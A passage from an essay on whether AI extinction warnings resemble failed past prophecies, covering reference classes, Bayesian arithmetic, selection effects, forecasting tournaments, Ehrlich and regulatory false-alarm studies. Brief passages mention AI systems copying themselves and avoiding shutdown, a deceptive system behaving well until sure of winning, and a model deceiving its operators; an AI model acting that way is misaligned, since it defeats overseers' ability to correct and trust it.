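A machine that redesigns itself does not obviously belong in the same class as the apocalypse in the Book of Daniel. Yudkowsky later suggested, as a rule of thumb, that if the new case differs from the members of the class more than they differ from one another, the forecaster is only drawing an analogy and should not cite the shopping experiments as support. Another forecaster objected that the distinction is a matter of degree. Even someone who predicts this year's shopping from last year's assumes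 that nothing important has changed, although that assumption is much easier to defend.

The rule also requires a way to measure difference, and people disagree about which differences count. AI warnings look a good deal like prophecies socially, because a small group announces a coming end and asks everyone to change course, but the evidence the two sides offer makes them look more like a dispute among engineers. As with the glued boots, the choice between these descriptions depends on why the earlier cases failed.

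### Reference class tennis

taw already knew about this difficulty. In an earlier post, taw's *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting*, the example was climate science. Considered as mainstream science, its findings are very probably right. Considered as highly politicized science, taw thought, they are far more likely to be wrong, and considered as the work of "science-y Doomsday predictors" they are almost certainly wrong. taw could see no clear rule for choosing among these classes, and suspected that an ingenious person could find one to suit any conclusion.

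Yudkowsky calls the resulting game "reference class tennis." He said that if he had to choose a class, he would group self-improving AI with the origin of life and the arrival of human intelligence, the two times when the process that designs complicated things itself changed. Anyone who expected things to continue much as before would have been badly wrong both times. The economist Robin Hanson instead compared AI with earlier jumps in the speed of economic growth, such as the one that followed the invention of agriculture, and concluded that after the next jump the economy would double every week or two. Yudkowsky objected that whatever happens, somebody will be able to say afterwards which class it belonged to.

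He prefers to reason about causes and accepts that this yields only vague predictions. In the discussion under taw's post, one participant asked for evidence that vague causal reasoning does better than chance when the outside view is unavailable. Another agreed that only a proper data set of past disputes could settle the question.

A third person imagined meeting a bear. Most land mammals are harmless and most carnivorous predators are dangerous, so is the bear dangerous? Someone replied that most carnivorous predators are tiny insects. The question is easy to answer for a real bear because bears are a narrower class with many known members, and because people know what claws do. There are no past cases of superhuman AI to form such a class, and experts disagree about whether and how it could do harm.

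One partial remedy is to agree on a class before knowing what answer it will give. As taw noted, planners can reasonably do this when they estimate the cost of a public project from the costs of earlier ones. Another is to look only at cases that belong to several classes at once. For AI, these might be warnings of human extinction that came from the people building the technology and described a mechanism others could check. That class is much more relevant than "beliefs in a new world", but it contains so few cases that it hardly has a base rate.

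Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, once admired the outside view and later asked people to stop using the phrase. It originally meant counting similar cases, but he found that people also used it for extending a trend, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias, and the feeling that an idea sounds like science fiction or a doomsday cult. The shopping experiments support counting similar cases. They don't support relying on the feeling, which still gains respectability from sharing a name with a tested method. Saying "reference class" instead would at least prompt people to ask which class is meant and why it was chosen.

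One of Kokotajlo's readers thought that his complaint about reference class tennis proved too much, because forecasting tournaments present the same problem. An entrant predicting whether Venezuela will have a coup in the next five years could count coups in Latin America, in oil-producing countries or under long-serving presidents, and there is no rule for choosing among them. Yet in the tournaments that the psychologist Philip Tetlock studied, forecasters who took base rates seriously tended to do better than those who relied on their own theories, so choosing a class cannot be hopeless. Kokotajlo, who had never objected to reference classes as such, agreed.

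The reply seems right about coups, but the same reader acknowledged that the choice may be much harder for other questions, and extinction is a likely example. Tournament questions usually resolve within a few years, so forecasters learn which of their choices were bad, but they can't get that kind of practice with extinction.

The same reader gave an example in which an earlier failure was informative. Some people had argued that AI systems reached the intelligence of an insect at about the time that computers matched the computing power of an insect's brain, so human-level intelligence should arrive with human-level computing power. But Nick Bostrom had written in 1998 that AI reached insect level in the 1970s, and the roboticist Hans Moravec thought in his book *Mind Children* that it had only recently happened. All of them were comparing what machines could do with their impressions of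 how clever an insect is, and their answers differed by decades. That is a reason to distrust a later argument that relies on the same kind of impression.

### The coffee argument

Critics of AI-risk advocacy often cite only a single failed warning. The blogger Scott Alexander came across one such argument, which he called the coffeepocalypse. It held that AI will be safe because people once worried about coffee, and coffee turned out to be safe.

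He answers that other warnings came true, and that the critic has given no reason to think the warning about AI is more like the one about coffee than like those. One failed warning shows only that warnings can fail, which everybody already knew. He still finds it hard to believe that intelligent people mean nothing more than this, so he looks for a stronger version of the argument.

People who cite failed predictions against AI-risk warnings often include overpopulation and global cooling. They may mean that technologies seldom go badly wrong, but neither of these is a technology. They may instead mean that the world has never ended, but both warnings were about large numbers of deaths, not everyone dying. Events that kill large numbers of people have happened, including the Black Death, the Second World War and the AIDS epidemic.

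One failed prediction, such as the one about coffee, gives people who are already unsure whether AI will be a disaster little reason to change their minds. Similarly, someone who doubts that he will win the lottery need not become less doubtful when he hears that somebody else won. The coffee example may be a reason for people who are certain of disaster to be less sure, but few people are certain.

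Alexander next suggested that coffee represents a long list of needless panics, such as those over marijuana and violent video games. This argument is more promising, but there is also a long list of dangers that people took too lightly, including tobacco, leaded petrol and the painkiller OxyContin. A critic who relies on the first list has to show that it is longer, or that AI has more in common with the items on it. Alexander doubted that anyone had done so.

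Finally, he asked whether coffee might be one small piece of evidence among many. Someone who argues that Russia will win a war may mention its good tanks without claiming that they will decide the outcome. How much a listener can learn from this depends on how the speaker came to choose tanks. If the speaker searched a hundred aspects of the war for a Russian advantage, he would have found one whichever side was stronger. If he picked an aspect at random and it favoured Russia, the listener has learned a little. Similarly, a critic could have found coffee by searching the history of false alarms for a funny one. Ballantyne's juror has the same reason to discount experts whom a lawyer chose.

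Coffee is a poor example of a false alarm. Kings and queens feared that coffee houses would foster revolution, and Alexander points out that people who met in them did contribute to the Glorious Revolution in England and to the French Revolution.

Alexander then noticed that he had once enjoyed an argument of the same form. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who thinks advanced AI could be very dangerous, likes to recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear power less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. Russell's point is that experts who call superintelligence impossible could be just as wrong. But experts have also said that perpetual motion is impossible, and they were right. Alexander admitted that he hadn't thought Russell's argument foolish when he first came across it, and supposed this might help him understand the people who talk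 about coffee.

Russell's story refutes the claim that a distinguished physicist can't be wrong about what is possible. But it is no better as evidence about AI than the coffee example, so an advocate who rejects one should not use the other.

### A worked example

How much a warning's resemblance to failed predictions should change a person's mind depends on how often true warnings also resemble them. The following numbers are invented to show the arithmetic.

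Suppose that you give a warning a 10 per cent chance of being true, and then learn that the people who issue it are unusually fervent. Suppose also that 80 per cent of false warnings come from fervent people, and so do 60 per cent of true ones. Out of 1,000 such warnings, 100 are true and 900 are false. Fervent people issued 60 of the true ones and 720 of the false ones, a total of 780. The chance that a fervent warning is true is therefore 60 in 780, or about 7.7 per cent. In the notation of probability theory, where the vertical bar means "given":

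P(true | fervent) = (0.10 × 0.60) ÷ (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.80) ≈ 0.077

So the resemblance is evidence, but lowering the estimated risk of extinction from 10 per cent to 7.7 per cent hardly matters, because someone who took a 10 per cent risk seriously would take a 7.7 per cent risk just as seriously.

If only 10 per cent of true warnings came from fervent people and everything else stayed the same, there would be 10 true fervent warnings and 720 false ones. The chance that a fervent warning is true would fall to 10 in 730, or about 1.4 per cent. If instead 90 per cent of true warnings came from fervent people, fervour would be evidence for the warning.

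| Share of false warnings with the feature | Share of true warnings with the feature | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the warning is true (starting from 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 0.125 | 1.4% |
| 80% | 60% | 0.75 | 7.7% |
| 80% | 80% | 1 | 10% |
| 80% | 90% | 1.125 | 11.1% |

The first column is the same in every row, so whether a resemblance counts as evidence depends on the second column, which shows how common the trait is among people whose warnings are true. People who make such comparisons rarely mention it. A critic who says that doomsday cults were fervent and wrong has supplied only the first column. Fervour may well be common among people with true warnings too, since a person who has discovered a real danger to everyone's life is also likely to be fervent about it. A habit of moving the date each time a prediction fails is probably much rarer among them, so it would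 be stronger evidence that a warning is false.

Critics can also exaggerate by counting related resemblances as separate evidence. If five features were independent and each had a likelihood ratio of 0.75, they would reduce the 10 per cent to about 2.6 per cent. But fervour, a small committed membership and talk of a final crisis tend to occur together. If the second and third always accompany the first, they add no further evidence. A commenter on taw's post made this point about using several reference classes at once, when belonging to one is already evidence of belonging to another. The starting figure can also lead to double counting. Someone who chose 10 per cent because most doomsday warnings are false has already counted the failed prophecies and should not lower the figure again because of them.

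### Why the record contains no extinctions

Warnings that came true are especially hard to find when the predicted event is human extinction, because nobody could have survived it. If humanity had died out in 1700, there would be no historians to record that somebody had predicted it. Anyone looking back will therefore find that every extinction forecast so far has failed. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect, because the conditions people need to exist limit what they can observe.

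To see how this affects a record of 0 per cent, imagine 1,000 inhabited planets where the risk of extinction is 1 per cent a century, and another 1,000 where it is 50 per cent. After five centuries, about 951 of the safer planets and 31 of the dangerous ones still have inhabitants. Historians on all 982 report that their species has never died out, so they can't tell from that record which kind of planet they live on.

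Survival may still be some evidence of safety. Most of the surviving planets are safe, so a historian who knew these numbers might reasonably bet that hers was safe too. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who survives a firing squad because all the expert marksmen miss. The prisoner would not be alive to wonder about it if they had hit him, but he still has reason to suspect that they missed on purpose. Philosophers disagree about when a survivor may reason like this. On either view, a count of zero is weaker evidence when people could not have observed any other count.

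The selection effect does not make extinction more likely or past doomsday prophets more credible. A preacher who calculated the date of the apocalypse from the ages of the patriarchs used a bad method, and people can recognize that without knowing how often worlds end.

Selection effects also don't excuse failed predictions of lesser disasters. A famine that killed half of humanity would leave survivors to record it, so if people have forecast many such famines and none has occurred, those failures count in full. In a comment under the climate post, taw answered the appeal to selection effects by arguing that most predicted catastrophes would leave survivors, and that the predictions were usually wrong by a wide margin. taw also argued that dangers generally come in different sizes, so if nuclear war had any real chance of destroying humanity, we would expect limited nuclear wars to kill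 millions every couple of years.

That is too strong, since fear of escalation might prevent small nuclear wars as well as large ones, and other commenters pointed to close calls and to civilizations that did collapse. But the general idea is sensible, and it applies to AI. An advocate who expects serious accidents before a final catastrophe has made a prediction that people could see fail. If an advocate instead expects no accidents, because a deceptive system would behave well until it was sure of winning, the forecast is harder to refute, but the advocate also can't expect accidents to provide evidence for it.

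### Using many classes at once

A forecaster who can't decide on one reference class can try many and see how far they disagree. In 2023 the researcher Zach Freitas-Groff did this for superhuman AI, in what he called a rough attempt and, as far as he knew, the first. His classes mostly contain events, whereas taw's contained beliefs. He asked how often species die out when a cleverer one appears, or how often an invention has a disastrous defect, rather than how often people who predict such things are right.

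For extinction he used five classes. The figures below are for a period of 50 years.

| Class | Some of what he counted | Range | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a more capable species | Large animals that died out soon after humans arrived; island birds lost to invading mammals | 0 to 67% | 6.7% |
| Other alleged threats to human survival | Asteroids, supernovas, biological weapons | 0 to 0.056% | 0.005% |
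| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | Inventions that did not cause extinction | 0.6 to 6.3% | 3.9% |
| AI systems so far | Frequency of critical incidents, extrapolated to the death of everyone | 0 to 0.10% | 0.07% |
| Defective products | Recalls of cars, medicines and meat | almost 0 to 58.5% | 2.3% |

His estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he interpreted and combined the classes. His averages ranged from about 0.03 to 4 per cent.

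He acknowledges that much of this spread comes from his own judgment. He gave less weight to classes he thought were less informative, and he had to decide which inventions would once have looked threatening. The type of average also matters. For the arrival of a more capable species, the ordinary weighted average is 6.7 per cent, but the geometric mean, which gives more influence to very small figures, is 0.5 per cent.

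No earlier invention has caused extinction, but an estimate based on that record can still put the risk from the next one above zero. Freitas-Groff started from a Beta distribution with both parameters set to 0.5, a standard assumption for an event about which one knows very little. After *n* threatening inventions and no extinctions, this assumption puts the chance of extinction from the next one at 0.5 ÷ (*n* + 1). Counting 81 inventions gives 0.6 per cent, the bottom of his range, and grouping them into about seven broad categories gives a little over 6 per cent, the top. The tenfold difference comes entirely from how the inventions are grouped.

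He also asked what level of risk the record would make implausible. If each of 81 inventions had carried a 5.5 per cent chance of killing everyone, the probability of surviving them all would have been about 1 per cent. The selection effect limits how far this result can rule out very dangerous inventions, because nobody would be alive to count inventions if one had killed everyone.

The class of other species does not have that problem, since humans can observe the extinction of other animals. But humans wiped out other species by hunting them, clearing their habitats and introducing rats, and it isn't clear that AI would do anything similar. A reader suggested that earlier kinds of human, who competed with our own species for the same resources, would be a closer match. Freitas-Groff found roughly 18 such species, of which perhaps one, the Neanderthals, had died out because of ours. He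 thought the evidence too uncertain to include.

He concluded that reference classes give some reason to worry about AI without relying on speculation, but that most of them do not support a better-than-even chance of doom. That is a fair reading of his figures. They count equally against taw's claim that the outside view leaves nothing to worry about and against any advocate's claim that history makes extinction the default outcome. But readers can't use them to determine whether the risk is closer to 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 6, which was the original disagreement.

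### How forecasters did on AI

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Eighty were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics over a few years. The other 89 were experts in the threats. Three years later, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scored the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions.

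Some of the questions suited base rates well. Scott Alexander notes in *The Extinction Tournament* that centuries of records suggest about a 25 per cent chance per century of a natural plague of the kind the tournament asked about, or 20 per cent for the years to 2100. Forecasters could then adjust that figure, for instance to account for improved medicine.

AI had no such record, so entrants looked for substitutes. Some pointed out that enthusiasts' earlier bold claims about human-level AI had been wrong. Others argued that people living in deserts, jungles and remote islands would be difficult to kill. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive by 2100, while the median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance.

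The difference may partly reflect who took part. About 42 per cent of the experts had been to an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Peter McCluskey, who competed as a superforecaster, recalled that many of the others saw recent progress in AI as the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments. He found this understandable, since anyone who followed AI through the headlines would have seen decades of exaggeration, but he thought the industry had switched to understating its progress.

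The early results on progress support him. The questions covered three tests of language models (mathematics, general knowledge and reading long texts) and the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. AI systems reached the Olympiad's gold-medal standard in July 2025.

| Outcome | Probability given by superforecasters | Probability given by experts |
|---|---|---|
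| Score reached on MATH (mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated the probability of these four outcomes. On average, the superforecasters put it at 9.7 per cent and the experts at 24.6 per cent.

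The other results make it hard to conclude that the outside view failed and that the people with detailed knowledge of AI were vindicated. Over all 38 questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant difference in accuracy between superforecasters and experts. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50.

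Individual forecasters from either group also failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Both rules are outside views of a kind, and they did well partly because many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events. The no-change rule would have failed on the AI tests, where scores rose a great deal. So the accuracy of an outside view of AI would have depended on whether it started from the history of disappointed enthusiasts or from recent test scores.

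None of this shows who is right about extinction. The Institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the short-term questions, such as the one about the gold medal, and their estimates of the long-term risks.

The superforecasters' answers suggest that their estimates of the danger depended heavily on how fast they expected AI to progress. Among those who answered a follow-up survey, the median forecast during the tournament was a 0.225 per cent chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100. When the survey asked them to assume that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070, the median rose to 1 per cent. If they expected AI to develop too slowly, by their own reasoning they underestimated the danger, though even 1 per cent is well below the experts' 3 per cent.

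Waiting will do little to settle disagreements about extinction risk. *The Extinction Tournament* considers people who are alive in 2100 and want to know whether 3 per cent or 0.4 per cent was the better estimate. Survival was 97 per cent likely on the first estimate and 99.6 per cent likely on the second, so it favours the lower estimate by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.03. If humanity does not survive, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. The tournament's organizers therefore rewarded long-range forecasters for predicting what other forecasters would say. Those who did this best tended to give lower estimates of risk, but they may simply have known their colleagues' views well.

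In 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues ran a smaller project to find the source of the disagreement, reported in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*. They recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical, nine of them superforecasters. The participants spent eight weeks reading, arguing and trying to find events before 2030 that would change each other's minds. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform humans at almost all economically important mental work by 2100, with medians of 88 per cent for the worried and 90 per cent for the sceptics.

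The sceptics based their expectations on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the many large mammals that died out after humans reached their continents. Both reference classes contained real cases, and each side could summarize the other's arguments well. The sceptics put little trust in arguments with many theoretical steps, but said that demonstrations of dangerous abilities in real systems would shift their views.

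Even so, one of the best test questions they found would be expected to close only about 5 per cent of the gap by 2030. That question was whether evaluators would see AI systems copy themselves and avoid shutdown. Over the eight weeks, the sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, while the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Rosenberg and colleagues report that six people in the worried group lowered their estimates, and that three of the six attributed this to the attention AI risk had begun to get from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4.

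## How often have past warnings turned out to be false?

*The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, an April 2026 essay by Ben Landau-Taylor in Palladium, lists the ways people have expected industrial technology to destroy civilization: first nuclear war, then pollution and resource exhaustion, overpopulation, global warming and now AI. Civilization is still here, and Landau-Taylor concludes that the demand for such apocalypses far exceeds the supply. He concedes that readers should judge each prediction's reasoning apart from the trend, and that technology's destructive power does grow over time.

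The concession matters because the warnings on his list have had very different outcomes. Those about nuclear war mostly concerned what would happen if one broke out, so eighty years without one can't show whether they exaggerated its effects. He argues separately that they did, citing smoke from Canadian wildfires in 2017 that cleared from the upper atmosphere much faster than models of "nuclear winter" had predicted. That is evidence about the mechanism, and its strength doesn't depend on the record of other apocalyptic predictions.

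Pollution is also a poor example of a false alarm. By his own account, most rich countries made industry clean up its smoke and waste in the 1970s, at considerable expense, and the problem is now mostly solved. People who said that pollution would make the planet uninhabitable may well have exaggerated, but governments paid to remove the danger. Warming is still going on, and AI is the case in dispute. Of the five warnings, the one about overpopulation is the clearest failure.

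The essay has a stronger example in Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister who foresaw a real danger but badly overestimated it. In 1932 he told Parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilization, mainly from the air. Bombers did wreck cities in the Second World War. The war killed about 7 per cent of Europe's people, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War of the seventeenth century, but civilization recovered.

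### Ehrlich's famines

Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich opened his 1968 book *The Population Bomb* by announcing that the battle to feed humanity was over. He predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now", and that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world death rate. The libertarian magazine Reason quotes this prologue in its obituary, *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* (2026).

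Ehrlich's famine prediction was wrong by a very wide margin. The World Peace Foundation's *Historical Trends in Famine Mortality* covers famines that killed more than 100,000 people each. They caused about 130 million deaths between 1870 and 1970, or 1.3 million a year, but fewer than 9 million between 1970 and 2022, or about 170,000 a year. Famines still break out nearly as often as they used to, and deaths have risen again recently. These figures leave out people who die slowly of poor nutrition, but Ehrlich also predicted a higher death rate from all causes, and Reason reports that it fell from 12 per 1,000 people in 1968 to 8 in 2023.

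Ehrlich's other forecasts also failed. The Los Angeles Times column *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything* (2026) says he expected America to ration water by 1974 and food by 1980. In 1980 he bet the economist Julian Simon that five metals would rise in price over the next ten years. Their combined price, adjusted for inflation, fell by more than half, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

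Ehrlich also once forecast something like extinction. The Western Journal's *Paul Ehrlich's 'Population Bomb' Failure Shows the Dangers of Scientific Alarmism* quotes his 1969 remark that unless people were extremely lucky, everybody would "disappear in a cloud of blue steam in 20 years". In 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his co-authors had predicted that humanity would be "squeezed to death" on November 13, 2026. *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026) explains that they assumed people would find enough food and that population growth would therefore keep accelerating towards infinity. Growth slowed instead, and many governments now worry about too few births.

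Ehrlich can't defend his prediction by saying that people listened to him and prevented the famines, because he had said that no crash programme could work. Some governments did work hard to prevent them. When drought struck the Indian state of Maharashtra in 1972, a public works programme employed as many as 5 million people at its peak. Our World in Data (2017) reports that the economist Jean Drèze credits such measures with averting a famine, while two demographers estimate that 130,000 more people died than usual. Farmers also raised their yields with new crop varieties and fertilizer.

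Ehrlich recommended population control, by compulsion if necessary. Demsas (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, notes that the Indian government sterilized more than 8 million people in 1976 and 1977, and sometimes made ration cards conditional on the operation. So some governments acted on a false alarm and people suffered for it, but this isn't why the famines he predicted didn't happen, since preventing births in 1977 could not have fed anyone in 1972.

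Ehrlich is therefore a fair example of a confident expert who was wrong. It's understandable that Issues & Insights' *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026) quotes him beside Coxon. But he is only one example, and critics chose him because his predictions failed so badly.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) tried to check a collection of such examples in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, looking for cases in which governments had acted against a danger that turned out not to exist. Hansen and Tickner presented the results again in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, published in a 2013 report for the European Environment Agency. The precautionary principle is the idea that governments may act against a serious threat before scientists have proved it. Its critics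 say it leads to a great deal of needless regulation.

They searched the literature and interviewed experts to gather 88 cases that somebody had called over-regulation. Most came from a few authors who were sceptical of health and environmental alarms. A case counted as a false alarm only if a regulator had acted, for instance with a ban or a compulsory warning label, and scientists later had at least "high confidence" that the suspected risk did not exist. The phrase comes from a scale used by climate scientists, on which it means 67 to 95 per cent confidence.

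| Verdict | Number of cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| No regulator acted | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in bacon |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

The four false alarms had little in common. After a new strain of swine flu infected soldiers at an American army base in 1976, President Ford set out to vaccinate the whole population against a pandemic that never came. In 1977 the United States required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin because it caused bladder cancer in rats, but scientists later concluded that the mechanism doesn't operate in humans. For years American regulators were reluctant to allow food to be irradiated to kill bacteria, although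 reviewers kept finding irradiated food safe to eat. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize in case southern corn leaf blight ruined the harvest again. The disease returned but did much less damage, probably because the weather had changed.

Hansen and Tickner argue that most of these decisions were reasonable when officials made them, even though the warnings turned out to be false. Nobody in 1977 could have known that rats were unusual. The new flu resembled the strain that killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919, and no new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic.

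### Cox's objection

The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, welcomed the attempt to count false alarms but thought the verdicts unreliable. He complained that the researchers called many risks real although nobody had demonstrated any harm. He said they had treated the worst plausible cases, which regulators often assume on purpose, as measurements. They had also counted guesses about how much contaminated soil children swallow as evidence that dioxin was dangerous, and taken statistical associations as proof of cause. By these criteria, he argued, even a nonexistent risk could be classified as real, which might explain why they found so few false alarms.

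The researchers published a reply the same year. In the 2013 chapter, Hansen and Tickner accept that other people might classify the cases differently, and say they listed every verdict so that others could repeat the exercise. They remain confident that genuine false alarms are a small part of the list.

If all 32 unsettled risks in the table proved imaginary, and regulators had acted on all of them, the number of false alarms would rise from 4 to 36, or 41 per cent of the list. Cox's complaint is about the 28 "real" risks, and reclassifying some of those as false alarms would raise the number further. Four is therefore a minimum under a strict rule, and it doesn't show that the other 84 warnings were right.

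Another difficulty is that a warning can be right about a danger but wrong about its scale. Critics of the warnings about acid rain had said that it posed little or no threat to American forests. A government assessment in 1996 found that most forests showed no known damage but that some sensitive ones, especially high-altitude spruce and fir, had been damaged. Hansen and Tickner therefore count the risk as real. That is fair if the question is whether there was any danger, but a prediction that America's forests would die would still have been wrong.

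Some of the critics, by contrast, used a looser standard for calling an alarm false. The American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*, which supplied many of the 88 cases, includes scares that exaggerated a very small risk, or in which nobody had weighed the risk against a product's benefits. By that definition, a scare can be "unfounded" even if the risk exists. People therefore disagree about how many alarms were false partly because they disagree about how much exaggeration makes an alarm false.

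### What the 88 cases can't show

The researchers started from cases that critics had already called false, so the figure of four out of 88 doesn't measure how often warnings in general turn out to be false. The result is a reason to check a critic's list of false warnings before relying on it.

The definition also excludes many of the alarms that people have in mind when they complain about scaremongering. Overpopulation isn't on the list, and Hansen and Tickner leave out the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism because no government acted on it. Large studies found no such link, but the claim frightened British parents and vaccination rates fell. Leaving it out makes sense in a study of regulation, but makes the study less useful to somebody deciding how far to trust a campaigner, since campaigners often fail to persuade governments.

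Hansen and Tickner nevertheless conclude that false alarms are few compared with dangers that governments ignored for too long, but they didn't measure how the two compare. The European Environment Agency had deliberately sought out examples of ignored dangers, and when it asked industry for examples of needless precaution, it received none it considered suitable. Hansen and Tickner also suggest that some companies deliberately spread the idea that regulators overreact, which may be true but doesn't show that the risks are real.

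A smaller study comes closer to giving a rate. Resources for the Future's *True Warnings and False Alarms* describes a book in which Allan Mazur of Syracuse University re-examined 31 public controversies over the health risks of technology between 1948 and 1971. Another researcher had picked them in the 1970s because they were controversial, before anyone knew how many of the warnings would prove justified. Mazur judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 (42 per cent) false.

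These judgments are open to dispute. In 1959 Americans were alarmed by cranberries that farmers had treated with a weedkiller suspected of causing cancer. Resources for the Future calls this alarm false, while Hansen and Tickner classify the evidence as unsettled. A sample of controversies also leaves out dangers that everybody accepted at once and scares that nobody noticed.

Mazur also looked for early signs that a warning was valid. Warnings were more likely to be valid if journalists had learned of them from ordinary research at a recognized scientific institution than from a government official or a citizens' group. Warnings that sources or journalists had hyped were as likely to be valid as the rest. Because Mazur studied both true and false warnings, his result suggests that hype has a likelihood ratio of about one, meaning that it is about equally common in both, although 31 cases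 are too few to detect a modest difference.

By Mazur's standard, a PauseAI protest deserves less weight than a published experiment in which a model deceives its operators. Hinton's warnings are harder to place, because he is an eminent scientist but his forecast of what AI may do is not an experimental result. The deception experiment would be evidence that a model can deceive people, but it would not show that a model could kill everyone.

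### Why a heeded warning can look false

Counting false alarms is also difficult because people respond to warnings. If their response prevents the disaster, later generations may doubt that the danger was real. The table sorts some of the cases by whether the danger was real and whether people acted.

| | People acted on the warning | People mostly ignored it for a long time |
|---|---|---|
| **The danger was real** | Ozone depletion; the Y2K computer bug, at least in part | Asbestos; leaded petrol |
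| **The danger was not real** | Swine flu in 1976; Ehrlich's famines | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |

Only the top right box contains disasters. A British factory inspector, Lucy Deane, reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was harming workers, but Britain didn't ban every type of asbestos until 1999, and it still kills thousands of people there each year. Doctors warned about leaded petrol in the 1920s, and the last country to sell it for cars stopped in 2021. In the other three boxes, the predicted disaster didn't happen, so someone who looks only at the outcome can't tell them apart.

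Calling a warning false whenever no disaster follows can overstate the number of false alarms. Suppose that 50 out of 100 warnings are about real dangers, and people prevent 40 of those 50 disasters. Only 10 disasters happen, so an observer using this rule would count 90 false alarms when there were only 50.

Ozone depletion is the best-known case of a real danger that people dealt with in time. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators would destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported severe thinning over Antarctica in 1985, governments signed a treaty against the gases in 1987, and the layer is now slowly recovering. Yet ozone depletion is one of the 88 alleged false alarms. Hansen and Tickner class it as a real risk, and Palladium's essay includes replacing the gases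 among the problems that industry solved.

Anyone whose prediction fails can say that disaster was averted because people listened, so that claim needs its own evidence. For ozone, scientists had measured the damage before the treaty took effect, and they knew how the gases caused it. Another check is to look at places that took no precautions. The American vaccination programme can't have prevented a swine flu pandemic, because officials stopped it after reaching only 40 million of about 200 million people, and the virus didn't reappear anywhere in the world that winter. By mid-December doctors had reported 107 cases of a rare nerve disease that the vaccine may have caused, six of them fatal.

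The Y2K bug falls between these two cases. Many older programs stored years as two digits, so they would read 2000 as 1900. The fault was real, since programmers could produce it by setting a computer's clock forward. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. One fault that slipped through was in a hospital laboratory in Sheffield, where a computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and more than 150 of them received wrong results from a test for Down's syndrome.

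But countries that had done much less to prepare for the Y2K bug, such as Italy and Russia, also had few serious failures. This suggests that the worst predictions, of blackouts and falling aeroplanes, were exaggerated and that some of the money was wasted. The comparison is imperfect, because those countries relied less on computers and could use software that American firms had already repaired. Without repairs, the bug would most likely have caused a lot of expensive trouble but no collapse.

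The same quarrel could follow any serious regulation of AI. If governments restrict the most powerful systems and nothing terrible happens, advocates will say the rules worked and critics will say there was never any danger. To settle it, researchers would need to know how often systems deceived people or escaped control before the rules, and whether companies or countries without the rules had more trouble. Evaluators would have to start keeping records before the rules took effect.

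### From health scares to extinction

Mazur's figure of 42 per cent doesn't carry over to a warning that AI could kill everyone. None of the warnings that Resources for the Future discusses was about the end of humanity, and a rate for pesticides and medicines is little help in estimating a danger that differs in cause and scale.

Scientists could also study most of these hazards while people lived with them. They could feed saccharin to rats and count cancers, and the warning label came off when the evidence changed. They can test today's AI models too, but the results apply to much more capable systems only if those systems behave similarly. "High confidence" that a suspected risk does not exist is hard to reach even for chemicals. When Hansen and Tickner wrote, the World Health Organization's cancer agency had listed only one substance as probably not a cause of cancer. By that standard,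 the extinction warning could remain "unsettled" for decades even if AI were safe.

Letting advocates claim success too easily would be equally unfair. If an AI system caused an accident that killed a thousand people, AI would count as a real risk under the rule that Hansen and Tickner applied to acid rain. But a forecast of extinction would still have failed, as Baldwin's did.

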